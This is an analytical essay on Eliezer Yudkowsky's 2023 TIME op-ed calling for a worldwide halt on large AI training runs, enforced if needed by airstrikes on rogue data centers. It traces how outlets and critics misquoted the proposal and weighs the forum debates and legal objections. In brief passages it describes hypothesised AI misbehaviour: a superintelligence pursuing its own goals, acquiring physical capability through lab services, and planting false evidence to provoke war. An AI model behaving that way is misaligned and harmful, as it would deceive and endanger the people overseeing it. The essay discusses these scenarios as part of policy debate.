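# How opponents of AI safety have used the 2023 proposal to airstrike rogue data centers

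## What the 2023 op-ed proposed

On March 29, 2023, TIME magazine published an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and wrote that states enforcing the ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Those nine words come from an article that is mostly about why he thinks advanced AI would kill everyone. Opponents of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm, have quoted and misquoted them ever since.

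TIME described Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had worked since 2001 on "aligning" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI is AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work, and aligning it means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and The Decoder, a technology news site, lists Yudkowsky as a co-founder. He had influenced the companies he wanted to shut down. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had credited him the month before with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the AI lab DeepMind find funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

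By 2023, Yudkowsky had little hope left for a technical solution. On April 1, 2022, he had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The announcement was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but he opened the post by stating flatly that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

### The pause letter

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, prompted the op-ed. The letter's signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, when it covered Yudkowsky's reply. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's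 *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the total later passed 30,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but that they were "asking for too little to solve it." The letter asked companies for a pause, so a signature is not evidence of what the signatory thought of airstrikes.

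### Why he expected extinction, and why he aimed at chips

Yudkowsky's argument in TIME starts with how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model. Nobody currently knows how to make such a system care about human beings. Without that care, he argued, a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) would pursue its own goals and, even if it didn't hate people, would value them only as something "made of atoms it can use for something else." Laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and he expected a smart enough AI to use services like that to get a foothold in the physical world.

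Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. He thought that making such AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he considered grounds for panic, and he thought DeepMind had no plan at all.

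Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later expanded the argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identifies three explicit premises in the book. These are that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The review adds that the book also relies on two unstated premises and barely argues for them. The op-ed's policy depends heavily on these premises. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely will see the same airstrike as a large, certain harm meant to prevent an improbable one.

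In his April 13, 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains that programmers make an AI by writing a fairly small piece of code that repeatedly adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting system talks like a person. They don't write the system itself the way they write a website. The adjusting process, called a training run, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers do on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A GPU cluster is a large number of these chips wired together at one site to work on a single job.

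The op-ed is about buildings and hardware because chips are the scarce part of AI development. Yudkowsky argues in the 2026 essay that land, companies and researchers are plentiful, so if one lab is shut, its staff will move to another, which will buy the chips instead. Chips are also physical objects that somebody makes, sells and plugs in, so a government can count them, unlike ideas.

### The enforcement passage

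In TIME, Yudkowsky set out what "would actually need to be done." He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he wrote, China had to be able to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He considered one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

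Yudkowsky first proposed shutting down all large GPU clusters, existing and new, and all large training runs. He also proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which would be lowered over the years as researchers find more efficient training methods. If a better algorithm halved the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a lab could stay under a fixed ceiling and still build a system that used to require twice the limit. A regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would therefore have to halve the ceiling too. Yudkowsky did not say what the ceiling should be at the start.

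A ceiling on computing power in one country would push the work into another, so Yudkowsky called for immediate multinational agreements to stop the prohibited activity from moving. He also wrote, "Track all GPUs sold." He did not elaborate, but a large cluster needs a great many chips, so sales records would help show where one might be under construction.

The op-ed brings up force only at this point. Under its proposal, if intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster," governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium. The proposal to airstrike rogue data centers completes the same sentence.

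In context, the airstrike clause is limited in several ways. Yudkowsky wrote it as a command with no named subject, but the surrounding text concerns agreements, intelligence services, diplomacy and "allied nuclear countries," so the actor is a state or a group of states. Nowhere does he suggest that private citizens should attack anything. The target is a large cluster that someone is building in defiance of a worldwide ban. This excludes ordinary data centers that host websites or bank records, as well as AI companies' sites when no ban exists, as was the case in March 2023 and still is. The words "be willing to" describe a readiness to act if someone violates the ban.

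The op-ed is less clear than later summaries suggest about what has to fail before a strike. In the passage, the agreement and the chip tracking are in place, a country starts building anyway, and the strike follows. Yudkowsky did not mention warnings, negotiations or sanctions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write, the user jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts under the op-ed's title. A commenter named Daniel Eth wrote that if the major powers had signed such a treaty, diplomacy would come first and then probably economic sanctions, and smaller countries might well give in before anyone used force. That is a sensible guess about how states would behave, but it was Eth's addition. Yudkowsky explicitly stated in his 2026 essay that diplomacy would have to fail first.

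"Airstrike" ordinarily means an attack with conventional bombs or missiles, and nothing in the passage suggests otherwise. But the op-ed does not use the word "conventional", and the next paragraph made some readers wonder whether the strikes could be nuclear.

### The sentence about nuclear war

Yudkowsky wanted governments to tell each other openly that stopping AI from causing extinction matters more to them than avoiding an all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-armed allies, he wrote, should also make clear that they are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from large training runs.

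These statements are severe enough that critics don't need to exaggerate them. The op-ed ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. That ranking follows from Yudkowsky's premises, since he expected superintelligence to leave no survivors, but it would be monstrous if those premises were badly wrong.

Yet accepting a risk of nuclear exchange is different from proposing to start one. If a nuclear-armed country built a forbidden cluster and threatened to retaliate against any attack on it, Yudkowsky's policy would have the allies strike the cluster anyway and accept some chance of a nuclear response. The strike itself would not be nuclear, and he did not recommend nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to join.

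VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted the op-ed's passages on airstrikes and nuclear exchange in full, yet reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept up the research. The op-ed contains no such threat, but Yudkowsky had not said who would fire first, and he wrote "nuclear exchange" one paragraph after "airstrike." Two days after the op-ed appeared, he added that he meant retaliation by the other country.

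### What he left open

The largest uncertainty is whether the proposal applies to states that never signed. Its plain wording covers them, since "a country outside the agreement" is one that has not joined. But "rogue" and "being violated" suggest breaking rules that apply to the violator, and a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it. The phrases can be reconciled if Yudkowsky, who wanted a worldwide moratorium, meant that a country could violate it without ever having agreed to it. Enforcing the moratorium against such countries is a much bigger claim than saying that treaty members should police each other.

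Within a day, David Mathers objected in the comments under jacquesthibs's post that attacking any country that builds AI above a certain level, "whether or not they sign up to the treaty," is not a way of enforcing a treaty. Eth replied by asking whether a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly built biological weapons would not also expect retaliation, possibly military. Another participant took "rogue" to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell, and someone replied that any such group would still be operating on some country's territory unless it put its computers on a ship.

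Mathers had the better reading of the text. Yudkowsky confirmed on March 31 that he meant non-signatories, and agreed with critics that this would be extraordinary. So people who defend the airstrike sentence as ordinary treaty enforcement understate it, much as some opponents exaggerate it. Ordinary enforcement would target a member state that cheated in secret, which the sentence's condition doesn't mention, though Yudkowsky would presumably have treated such a state at least as harshly.

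He also left out much that a real treaty would have to contain. He set no size at which a cluster becomes large, and did not say who would judge the intelligence or how sure they would have to be. He did not say how many countries must join before the agreement could claim authority over the rest, or how much nuclear risk he meant by "some." The word "building" implies that a strike could come before the site had trained anything, and he did not discuss the people who might be working there.

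### Two wordings, and one day to write

The line on exceptions in the op-ed's enforcement passage differs slightly between copies. TIME published it as "No exceptions for governments and militaries," but the excerpts that jacquesthibs posted about ninety minutes after publication have "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries."

The TIME wording is best treated as the original, because Data Center Dynamics and VICE both quoted it in their coverage and a later full-text repost on the forum has it as well. MIRI also put the article on its own website, with a note that TIME had published it on March 29. The source of the longer line is unclear. The excerpts may preserve an early version of TIME's page that an editor then changed, or the difference may have a more ordinary cause. The difference matters little, because an earlier sentence in both versions already rules out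 all exceptions. The airstrike sentence is the same in both, except that Data Center Dynamics printed "data center" as two words.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls that TIME gave him one day to write the piece so that it would be topical. His is the only account of this, and he gave it three years later, but it fits the op-ed's first line, where he describes the pause letter as "published today." The short deadline may help explain why he wrote so little about the steps between the treaty and the airstrike. He does not offer it as an excuse for the airstrike sentence, though. He writes that he thought he was putting that part "quite carefully," and that even out of context the words should have made clear that he meant force by states.

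## The White House briefing and the first headlines

On March 30, 2023, less than a day after TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed, a reporter in the White House briefing room quoted its prediction that everyone on Earth would die. Nobody in the room mentioned airstrikes or data centers, though the op-ed is now best known for its sentence about airstrikes.

### The exchange on March 30

The White House transcript covers nearly an hour of questions, many of them about Russia's arrest of the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich, a school shooting in Nashville and the failure of two banks. AI came up late, right after a question about whether President Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game. The transcript labels every questioner "Q," but the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, addressed the reporter who asked about AI as Peter, and Fox News identified him as its White House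 correspondent, Peter Doocy.

Doocy started with the pause letter. He said a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the administration to regulate it, and he asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for AI developers from October 2022, already dealt with several of the challenges in the letter. She added that a "comprehensive process," a phrase she used five times in the exchange, was under way to give the government a single approach to AI.

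Doocy then cited "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who, he said, believed that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. She and others laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" She referred back to the comprehensive process and said that the administration had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she gave much the same answer. After more laughter, she thanked him "for the drama" and called on someone else, who apologized for returning to "a little more serious topic," the arrest in Russia.

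Doocy did not name Yudkowsky or TIME, and Jean-Pierre spoke only of the letter. She may not have known that the op-ed existed, so we can't infer from her answers what the administration thought of bombing data centers. Fox News later asked about the White House's concerns. Jean-Pierre referred the network to the National Security Council, which still had not sent a comment on the call for a moratorium more than 24 hours later.

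The six words Doocy quoted are exactly as Yudkowsky wrote them, but the condition in front of them was Doocy's own summary. Yudkowsky wrote in the op-ed that extinction was the "most likely result" of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, and he proposed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs as the remedy. Doocy combined the two and widened "large training runs" to all AI development, which is fair enough for a spoken question. He was a reporter trying to get an answer from a press secretary, not campaigning against AI safety. He played the question for laughs, but he also kept asking whether the government took the danger seriously, which is a question Yudkowsky wanted people to ask.

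The airstrike sentence does not appear in the transcript. A search found no other White House briefing that quoted it, but can't rule out a passing mention at a later one. When people connect the op-ed with the White House, they have the March 30 exchange in mind, and its wording is settled.

### How the two lines got mixed up

Two early news reports gave the wrong day for the briefing, which took place on a Thursday. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* both said it was on Friday. The error may have come from Jean-Pierre ending the briefing by wishing everybody a great weekend. Apart from the date, Mediaite printed the exchange nearly word for word.

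Asher's story put Doocy's words, "if there is not an indefinite pause on AI development," in quotation marks as if the expert from MIRI had said them. It turned Jean-Pierre's separate remarks about a process and a blueprint into a "comprehensive blueprint in place," a phrase she never used. It also said she was responding to a letter from "the institute," but the only institute mentioned up to that point was MIRI, and the letter came from the Future of Life Institute. These errors did Yudkowsky no harm and show no sign of malice, but by April 1 loose transcription had already led a newspaper to print an invented quotation in a story about the op-ed.

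Neither outlet mentioned airstrikes. The link between airstrikes and the briefing probably came from people who described the op-ed by its most notorious line and then reported, correctly, that the op-ed had come up at the White House. In the forum thread that jacquesthibs started, someone announced that "it" had made it to the press briefing. That was true of the op-ed, since Doocy had quoted six words of it. But many people in the thread had been arguing about bombing data centers, and they could easily have taken "it" to mean the bombing.

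One online biography of Yudkowsky does the same thing without making a false claim about the quotation. It introduces the op-ed as a suggestion that countries should be willing to bomb data centers. The next sentence says the article was so provocative that a reporter asked President Biden about AI safety at a press briefing. This is wrong, because Biden was not the person answering questions. More importantly, the bombing is all readers have learned about the article by then, so they would naturally conclude that the reporter asked about it.

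### Outlets that left the airstrike out

Several of the first news stories about the op-ed did not mention the airstrike sentence. Business Insider led with "shut it all down." The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, put the extinction line in the headline of its early report, *‘The Sky Is Not Falling’ Versus ‘Everyone On Earth Will Die’*, and quoted Yudkowsky on how an AI might use laboratories that make proteins to order. If anything, the report softened his forecast by calling what he had described as the most likely result a "salient risk."

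Fox News covered the op-ed before Doocy asked his question. It quoted the enforcement passage from "Shut it all down" to "No exceptions for governments and militaries," leaving out the next few lines, which contain the multinational agreements, the chip tracking and the airstrike. A New York Post story, which the broadcaster Glenn Beck linked to from his website, ended its quotation at the same place. The Post may have worked from Fox's version, or both may have been short of space. Two outlets with large conservative audiences therefore covered the op-ed without using the airstrike sentence.

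Coverage that left out the airstrike was no milder. Fox News wrote that countries should "even consider using nuclear weapons" and finished the sentence with Yudkowsky's real words, "if that's what it takes to reduce the risk of large AI training runs." In the op-ed, those words follow a statement that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange." Fox changed accepting a risk that someone else would use nuclear weapons into considering using them. Because the second half of Fox's sentence is genuine and in quotation marks, a reader has little reason to doubt the first half.

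Both outlets also changed Yudkowsky's claim about nuclear war. He had written that preventing "AI extinction scenarios" should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Fox and the Post wrote that shutting down powerful AI development should take priority. Many people who would accept a terrible war to prevent everyone's death would not accept one to stop companies from building better software.

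### Word by word

Four outlets led with the use of force: Data Center Dynamics, VICE, the technology news site Futurism, and AI Magazine, in *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed*. The original proposal calls for states bound by an agreement to be ready to destroy, by airstrike, a "rogue datacenter" in "a country outside the agreement." The table shows which parts of this appear in each outlet's headline and opening lines, and what appears further down. The wording of Futurism's headline is taken from the article's web address.

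| Outlet | Treaty | "Rogue" | State as the actor | Weapon | Further down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Dynamics | No, but a "ban" | Yes | No | Airstrike | The whole passage, quoted |
| AI Magazine | No | Yes | No | Bombs | Agreements and airstrikes, but no "country outside the agreement" |
| Futurism | No | No | No | Bombs | The airstrike sentence, but no call for agreements |
| VICE | No | No | Yes | Nuclear threats, with airstrikes | The whole passage, quoted |

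None of the four mentioned the treaty in a headline or an opening line. This is a large omission, because the treaty is what separates the proposal from a plan to start bombing companies, though it is unsurprising when a headline has room for only a dozen words. Data Center Dynamics at least mentioned a ban on large GPU clusters in its headline, so a reader could guess that "rogue" meant breaking the ban. Its article, like VICE's, quoted the enforcement passage in full.

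"Rogue" is the only word in the airstrike clause that limits the target. Futurism put "bomb datacenters" in its article's URL, a phrase that would cover any data center. VICE, in its second paragraph, described the target as "the GPU clusters training AI," which in March 2023 fit the clusters of every major AI company. Yudkowsky did want those clusters shut down, but by agreement and by law. Omitting "rogue" conflates that proposal with the airstrikes and makes it sound as though he wanted to bomb all of the clusters.

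AI Magazine kept the word "rogue" in its headline and in its opening line, "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity," but left readers without a clear idea of what the data centers had gone rogue from. The article says that data centers serve as an AI's "digital neurological cortices," so destroying the AI would mean obliterating the buildings that power it. This suggests an emergency in which an AI has already escaped control. Yudkowsky instead proposed to strike before anyone had built such an AI, partly because he expected that afterwards it would be too late.

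The magazine also made the proposal firmer as the article went on. Its headline said rogue data centers "may need to be destroyed." Several paragraphs later, it described Yudkowsky as arguing that they "must be destroyed," and near the end that they should be destroyed by airstrikes "if necessary." His own phrase was "be willing to." Data Center Dynamics was closer to his wording with "prepared to," although it changed "destroy" to "blow up."

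AI Magazine probably worked from the Data Center Dynamics article rather than directly from TIME. The two articles define AI alignment in almost identical sentences and use many of the same quotations. Data Center Dynamics quoted the enforcement passage, but AI Magazine paraphrased it and left out the country outside the agreement. If AI Magazine did work from that article, the condition was lost in the ordinary rewriting of a secondhand source, by someone with no evident quarrel with Yudkowsky.

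Yudkowsky's sentence didn't say who would do the bombing, which contributed to the confusion. The nearest words that identify the actor, "conflict between nations," are in the part that headline writers cut. Data Center Dynamics and AI Magazine both supplied "we," which could mean a government, humanity or a group of activists. VICE was the most misleading of the four outlets about weapons, but it was the only one to state at the top that Yudkowsky was addressing "the countries of the world."

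The VICE headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, doesn't mention airstrikes or data centers. It has some basis in Yudkowsky's paragraph about nuclear exchange, but like the Fox and Post headlines, it replaces extinction by AI with developing AI. The article's first sentence adds that countries should use "the threat of nuclear war" to stop AGI. The article then treats war as the "inevitable" outcome of his policy, although he had written of "some risk."

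VICE also made smaller errors. It described the ceiling on computing power as a ceiling on "power draw," which means electricity use. In another misquotation, it said Yudkowsky wanted to frame the issue as "anything but a conflict of national interests." He had written "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests," which means about the same thing and which VICE had quoted correctly a few paragraphs earlier.

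Futurism was unusual in being fairly sympathetic, and its article closed by suggesting that someone who had spent his life on the dangers of AI might be worth listening to. Yet it opened by describing Yudkowsky as calling on the world to "militantly put an end to" AI, and it attached the phrase "by any means necessary" to his real words, "just shut it all down." The added phrase is outside the quotation marks, so it is not strictly a misquotation, but few readers check where a quotation ends. The article later quoted the airstrike sentence with "a country outside the agreement" intact, but it had left out the line calling for multinational agreements, so readers weren't told what "the agreement" was. In place of that line, Futurism warned of "hell to pay" if "anyone" violated the coming "sanctions."

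Quotations continued to depart from the op-ed's wording after that spring. Later in 2023, Fox News Radio promoted an interview with Yudkowsky with a notice saying he believed "we may need a 'shooting war'" to stop a country that refused to comply. The op-ed uses the phrase "shooting conflict" and asks governments to fear one less than a breach of the ban, which is different from saying one may be needed. Yudkowsky may have used the words "shooting war" in the interview itself. The notice did mention international agreements, so readers would know what the country was refusing to comply with.

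### Who shortened it first

By March 31, two days after the op-ed appeared, VICE had published a version that left the treaty and the word "rogue" out of the top of the story. Data Center Dynamics ran its story in the same week as the pause letter. So from the beginning, journalists were publishing paraphrases that left out one or more of the airstrike sentence's conditions, without needing an example from opponents of AI safety.

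It is harder to show that they did so before opponents did. VICE's own article is partly news and partly an attack on Yudkowsky. It accuses him of "inventing a monster" and dismisses current AI systems as "stochastic parrots," programs that string words together without understanding. But it also argues that governments should deal with harms already taking place, such as police facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. It does not defend the AI industry, and accelerationists would probably not see it as an ally.

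Some opponents of the pause made other arguments. The Daily Wire quoted Daniel Castro, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who called the pause letter's claims "outrageous and unfounded" and argued that a halt would give China an advantage. Castro didn't mention airstrikes, but he was responding to the letter, which doesn't mention them either, so his silence is only weak evidence of what opponents thought of the op-ed.

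People who shared Yudkowsky's fears also shortened the sentence. In the thread under jacquesthibs's post, a commenter who said they were frightened of AGI wrote that "Bombing Chinese data centers is suicidal." The op-ed does not single out China as a target. It was reasonable for the commenter to consider the hardest case for such a policy, a nuclear power that stays outside the agreement. But "Chinese data centers" is much easier to remember than the conditions that would have to be met before a strike.

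Of the openly hostile versions, Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* bears most directly on the order of events. The newsletter blamed the fear of AI on "a very niche subculture of Bay Area zealots" and mocked Yudkowsky as their "beloved nerd king." Its title omits the word "rogue" and any mention of a treaty or state, and it turns a willingness to strike into a command. The piece calls the op-ed Yudkowsky's latest in TIME, so it probably came out soon afterwards, but it could have appeared before or after the VICE story. Journalists and opponents most likely shortened the sentence independently and at about the same time, each starting from the nine words that were easiest to quote on their own.

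## Objections from critics who quoted the proposal accurately

A day after TIME published the op-ed, Effective Altruism Forum user titotal (2023) quoted its whole enforcement passage and argued against it in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*. (Brinkmanship means pushing a confrontation toward war in the hope that the other side gives way, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, here meaning human extinction.) The user took Yudkowsky to mean that states should threaten to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries, and offered to edit the post if that was wrong. The reading was fair. The threatened strike would be conventional, but the country it hit could respond with nuclear weapons.

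titotal conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is nearly certain. The post is for people who put the odds much lower, which titotal believed was most of the forum.

### Threatening a nuclear power

titotal's main argument turns the situation around. Suppose Xi Jinping became convinced that AI was an imminent threat to humanity and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb the data centers of Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%. American leaders would suspect a bluff. They would also expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who saw the tactic work. They would probably speed up AI research in the hope of a defense against nuclear weapons, and hide data centers where bombs couldn't reach them. After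 six months China would have to back down, having gained nothing, or attack California and perhaps start a nuclear war.

titotal acknowledged that the op-ed proposed an agreement among many states, not an ultimatum from one. But if a nuclear-armed country refuses to join and ignores all other pressure, the alliance ends up in Xi's position.

RobertM replied under the post that the comparison with blackmail was mistaken. A blackmailer who gets one concession can come back for another, but the treaty's members would have nothing more to demand once no data center capable of very large training runs existed. Daniel Eth repeated that gentler measures would come first.

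titotal answered by comparing two treaties, identical except that one includes a policy of bombing data centers in nuclear-armed states. The two differ only when such a state starts building a cluster and everything gentler has failed. Diplomacy and sanctions are available under both, so their merits can't count in favor of the bombing clause. This is a good argument, but it leaves out deterrence. A country that expects an attack may never start building, so the clause could do its work without anyone using it.

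The threat of an airstrike deters a country only if the country believes it. VICE's headline overstated the op-ed, but the article soundly objected that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, it "would start a war, full stop." A government that knows this has reason to doubt that the alliance would carry out a strike. Past promises don't remove that doubt. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine written assurances of its sovereignty in exchange for the nuclear warheads on its soil. When Russia invaded in 2022, the United States and Britain sent weapons but did not fight.

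titotal allowed that a disaster could change the calculation. If an AI trained on a cluster of GPT-4's size had already killed millions of people, both sides might think of such clusters as "super-nukes," and the threat might work. But governments that frightened would have other options too. They could put billions or even trillions of dollars into alignment research, and try to cut a holdout off from chips and the internet. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, argues that a treaty would probably not need military enforcement at all. If leaders understood that the race endangered all of them, no rational state would want to build superintelligence so long as it had even limited trust that others weren't building it. The paper still gives force a role, since it suggests that the "specter" of conflict may be enforcement enough. Eth's answer was that most countries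 might take the risk seriously while a few rogue nations went ahead anyway, and that is the case the airstrike sentence is about.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much a single strike would lower the risk of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a one in five chance of setting off a nuclear war that kills a billion people. That is an expected 200 million deaths, or about 2.5% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the strike is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. On Yudkowsky's estimates it easily does. The critic titotal thought the chance that any individual cluster would cause the apocalypse was minuscule. Another critic of the op-ed put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century above 10%, but the risk from any single system trained in the next five years below 1%. So someone can be very worried about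 AI and still reject the strike, because it removes only one cluster. A defender can reply that tolerating one forbidden cluster would end the ban, so the strike prevents all the clusters that would follow.

titotal also worried that an AI bent on destroying humanity could exploit the policy by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters in, say, Russia. Eth and RobertM replied that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would hardly need a nuclear war. They were probably right, but false intelligence doesn't require a scheming AI. Eth himself noted that governments have used false claims about weapons of mass destruction to justify immoral wars. MIRI's Technical Governance Team later tried to deal with this in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a member country has to let inspectors into a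 suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand. A country outside the agreement has no such duty, so the evidence would be thinnest where a mistake could start a war.

### The cost to AI safety

jacquesthibs, who had posted the op-ed's excerpts on the forum, wrote within hours that the proposal wouldn't work. People worried about AI would therefore lose credibility for nothing, and would find it harder to work with those who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. As evidence of the reaction, jacquesthibs posted links to 19 critical tweets.

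A commenter named lilly doubted that the tweets were typical and sent the article to four friends who had no connection to AI or effective altruism. All four came away in favor of slowing AI down or adding safeguards, though two found the article overwrought. This was a tiny sample, and lilly did not report any reaction to the airstrike sentence. The friends had also read that sentence within a long article about extinction, whereas most people would later see it on its own in a hostile post.

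Others on the forum thought offending people might be worth it. NickLaing argued that extreme demands can increase support for more moderate groups in the same cause. Brian Tomasik saw a choice between staying friendly with AI companies and alarming governments enough to restrain them, and said the op-ed helped with the second. He also warned that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people would decide it had been a false alarm. By March 31 jacquesthibs was more hopeful too, partly because Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter.

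None of this settles whether the op-ed gained AI safety more support than it lost. The critics have a better case against the airstrike sentence itself. Even a sympathetic commentator, who called the proposal the only sane one given Yudkowsky's premises, would have asked for the same treaty but left out the two lines that people kept quoting.

Carrying out the policy could do far more harm than publishing it. One critic predicted that if a nuclear war began over alignment, survivors would hate the word "alignment" more than people now hate "eugenics," and with better reason. The critic also expected them to find it harder to cooperate on anything, including AI.

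### Countries that never signed

A country that hasn't signed a treaty on AI breaks no promise by developing AI. titotal imagined that Uganda builds an AI for medical research, hoping to cure a disease that plagues the country. Other states, with which it has no agreement, order it to stop and bomb it when it doesn't. RobertM thought the example too unlikely to matter, and compared training such a system to forcing other people to play Russian roulette, which nobody has the right to do, however good their reasons. That comparison works only if training the system is that dangerous. The example also isn't so remote from the op-ed, in which Yudkowsky considered an exception for biology but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

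International law supports the critics here. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce well in advance that they were willing to strike, and that announcement could itself be a prohibited threat.

In practice, too, no coalition bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for staying out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and building nuclear weapons.

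David Abecassis, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, has since described the proposed agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. On this view, the coalition acts because its members are in danger, whether or not the other country promised anything. Article XII of a draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes this approach. It allows military action against members and non-members alike, and cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

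Self-defense is a more honest basis than treaty enforcement, but it is legally shaky. Article 51 allows self-defense when "an armed attack occurs," and building a data center isn't an armed attack. Under the draft, members also agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but they can't agree to that on behalf of the country they bomb.

### Osirak

Yudkowsky accepted that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he offered a precedent. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without the raid, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. On the forum, the commenter JWS had already cited the same raid, along with Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected secret nuclear facility in Syria. In what JWS called a layperson's account, neither attack led to a war. Defenders of the op-ed thus argue that a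 state can bomb a dangerous site in another country and set back that country's program without provoking anything worse than threats and proxy conflict.

The law is less helpful to them. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 to condemn it, with the United States in favor. *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* calls the attack a "clear violation" of the Charter and cites Article 2(4) (United Nations, 1981). It also notes that Israel had not joined the NPT. Iraq had joined, so a country outside the main nuclear treaty had attacked a country inside it, the reverse of what the op-ed proposed.

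One forum critic thought Israel had been right to attack but rejected the raid as a precedent. No treaty had authorized it, and the critic knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. An alliance that declares in advance that it will bomb any outsider with a large enough computing cluster would be doing something new.

Jason, another commenter, pointed out that in both 1981 and 2007 a nuclear power attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia over its conduct. Osirak is therefore weak evidence about the kind of strike that worried titotal. The raid's effect on Iraq is also in doubt, since some historians believe it drove Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons program. titotal had predicted a similar response from a country whose data centers were threatened.

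So the example supports only the modest claim that a state may sometimes destroy a weaker country's facility without starting a war, and face little more than condemnation. Someone who thinks the facility could kill everyone may reasonably decide to break the law, but should say that they are choosing to break it.

### The comparison with other arms control

Defenders of the airstrike sentence most often said there was nothing strange about it. RedStateBlueState, commenting under titotal's post, said Yudkowsky was just describing how states would enforce a treaty. Larks compared it to the law against murder, under which police come to arrest an offender and shoot if the offender resists. Rob Bensinger, who thought the proposal was good, wrote that, given the belief that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, only its frankness was unusual.

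David Mathers replied that Larks's argument would justify state violence against any threat, while titotal's objections were about this particular threat. Another commenter, dsj, denied that treaties generally rest on force, writing that most rely on economic sanctions or on the knowledge that if one side cheats, the other will too.

Nuclear and biological weapons are still the right comparison, because the harm crosses borders and a single holdout can cause it. Governments have long kept airstrikes on nuclear enrichment plants as an option, even though one more nuclear-armed country would not come close to threatening human extinction. AI may be easier to control in one respect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a proponent of the treaty observes that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over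 rivals, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else.

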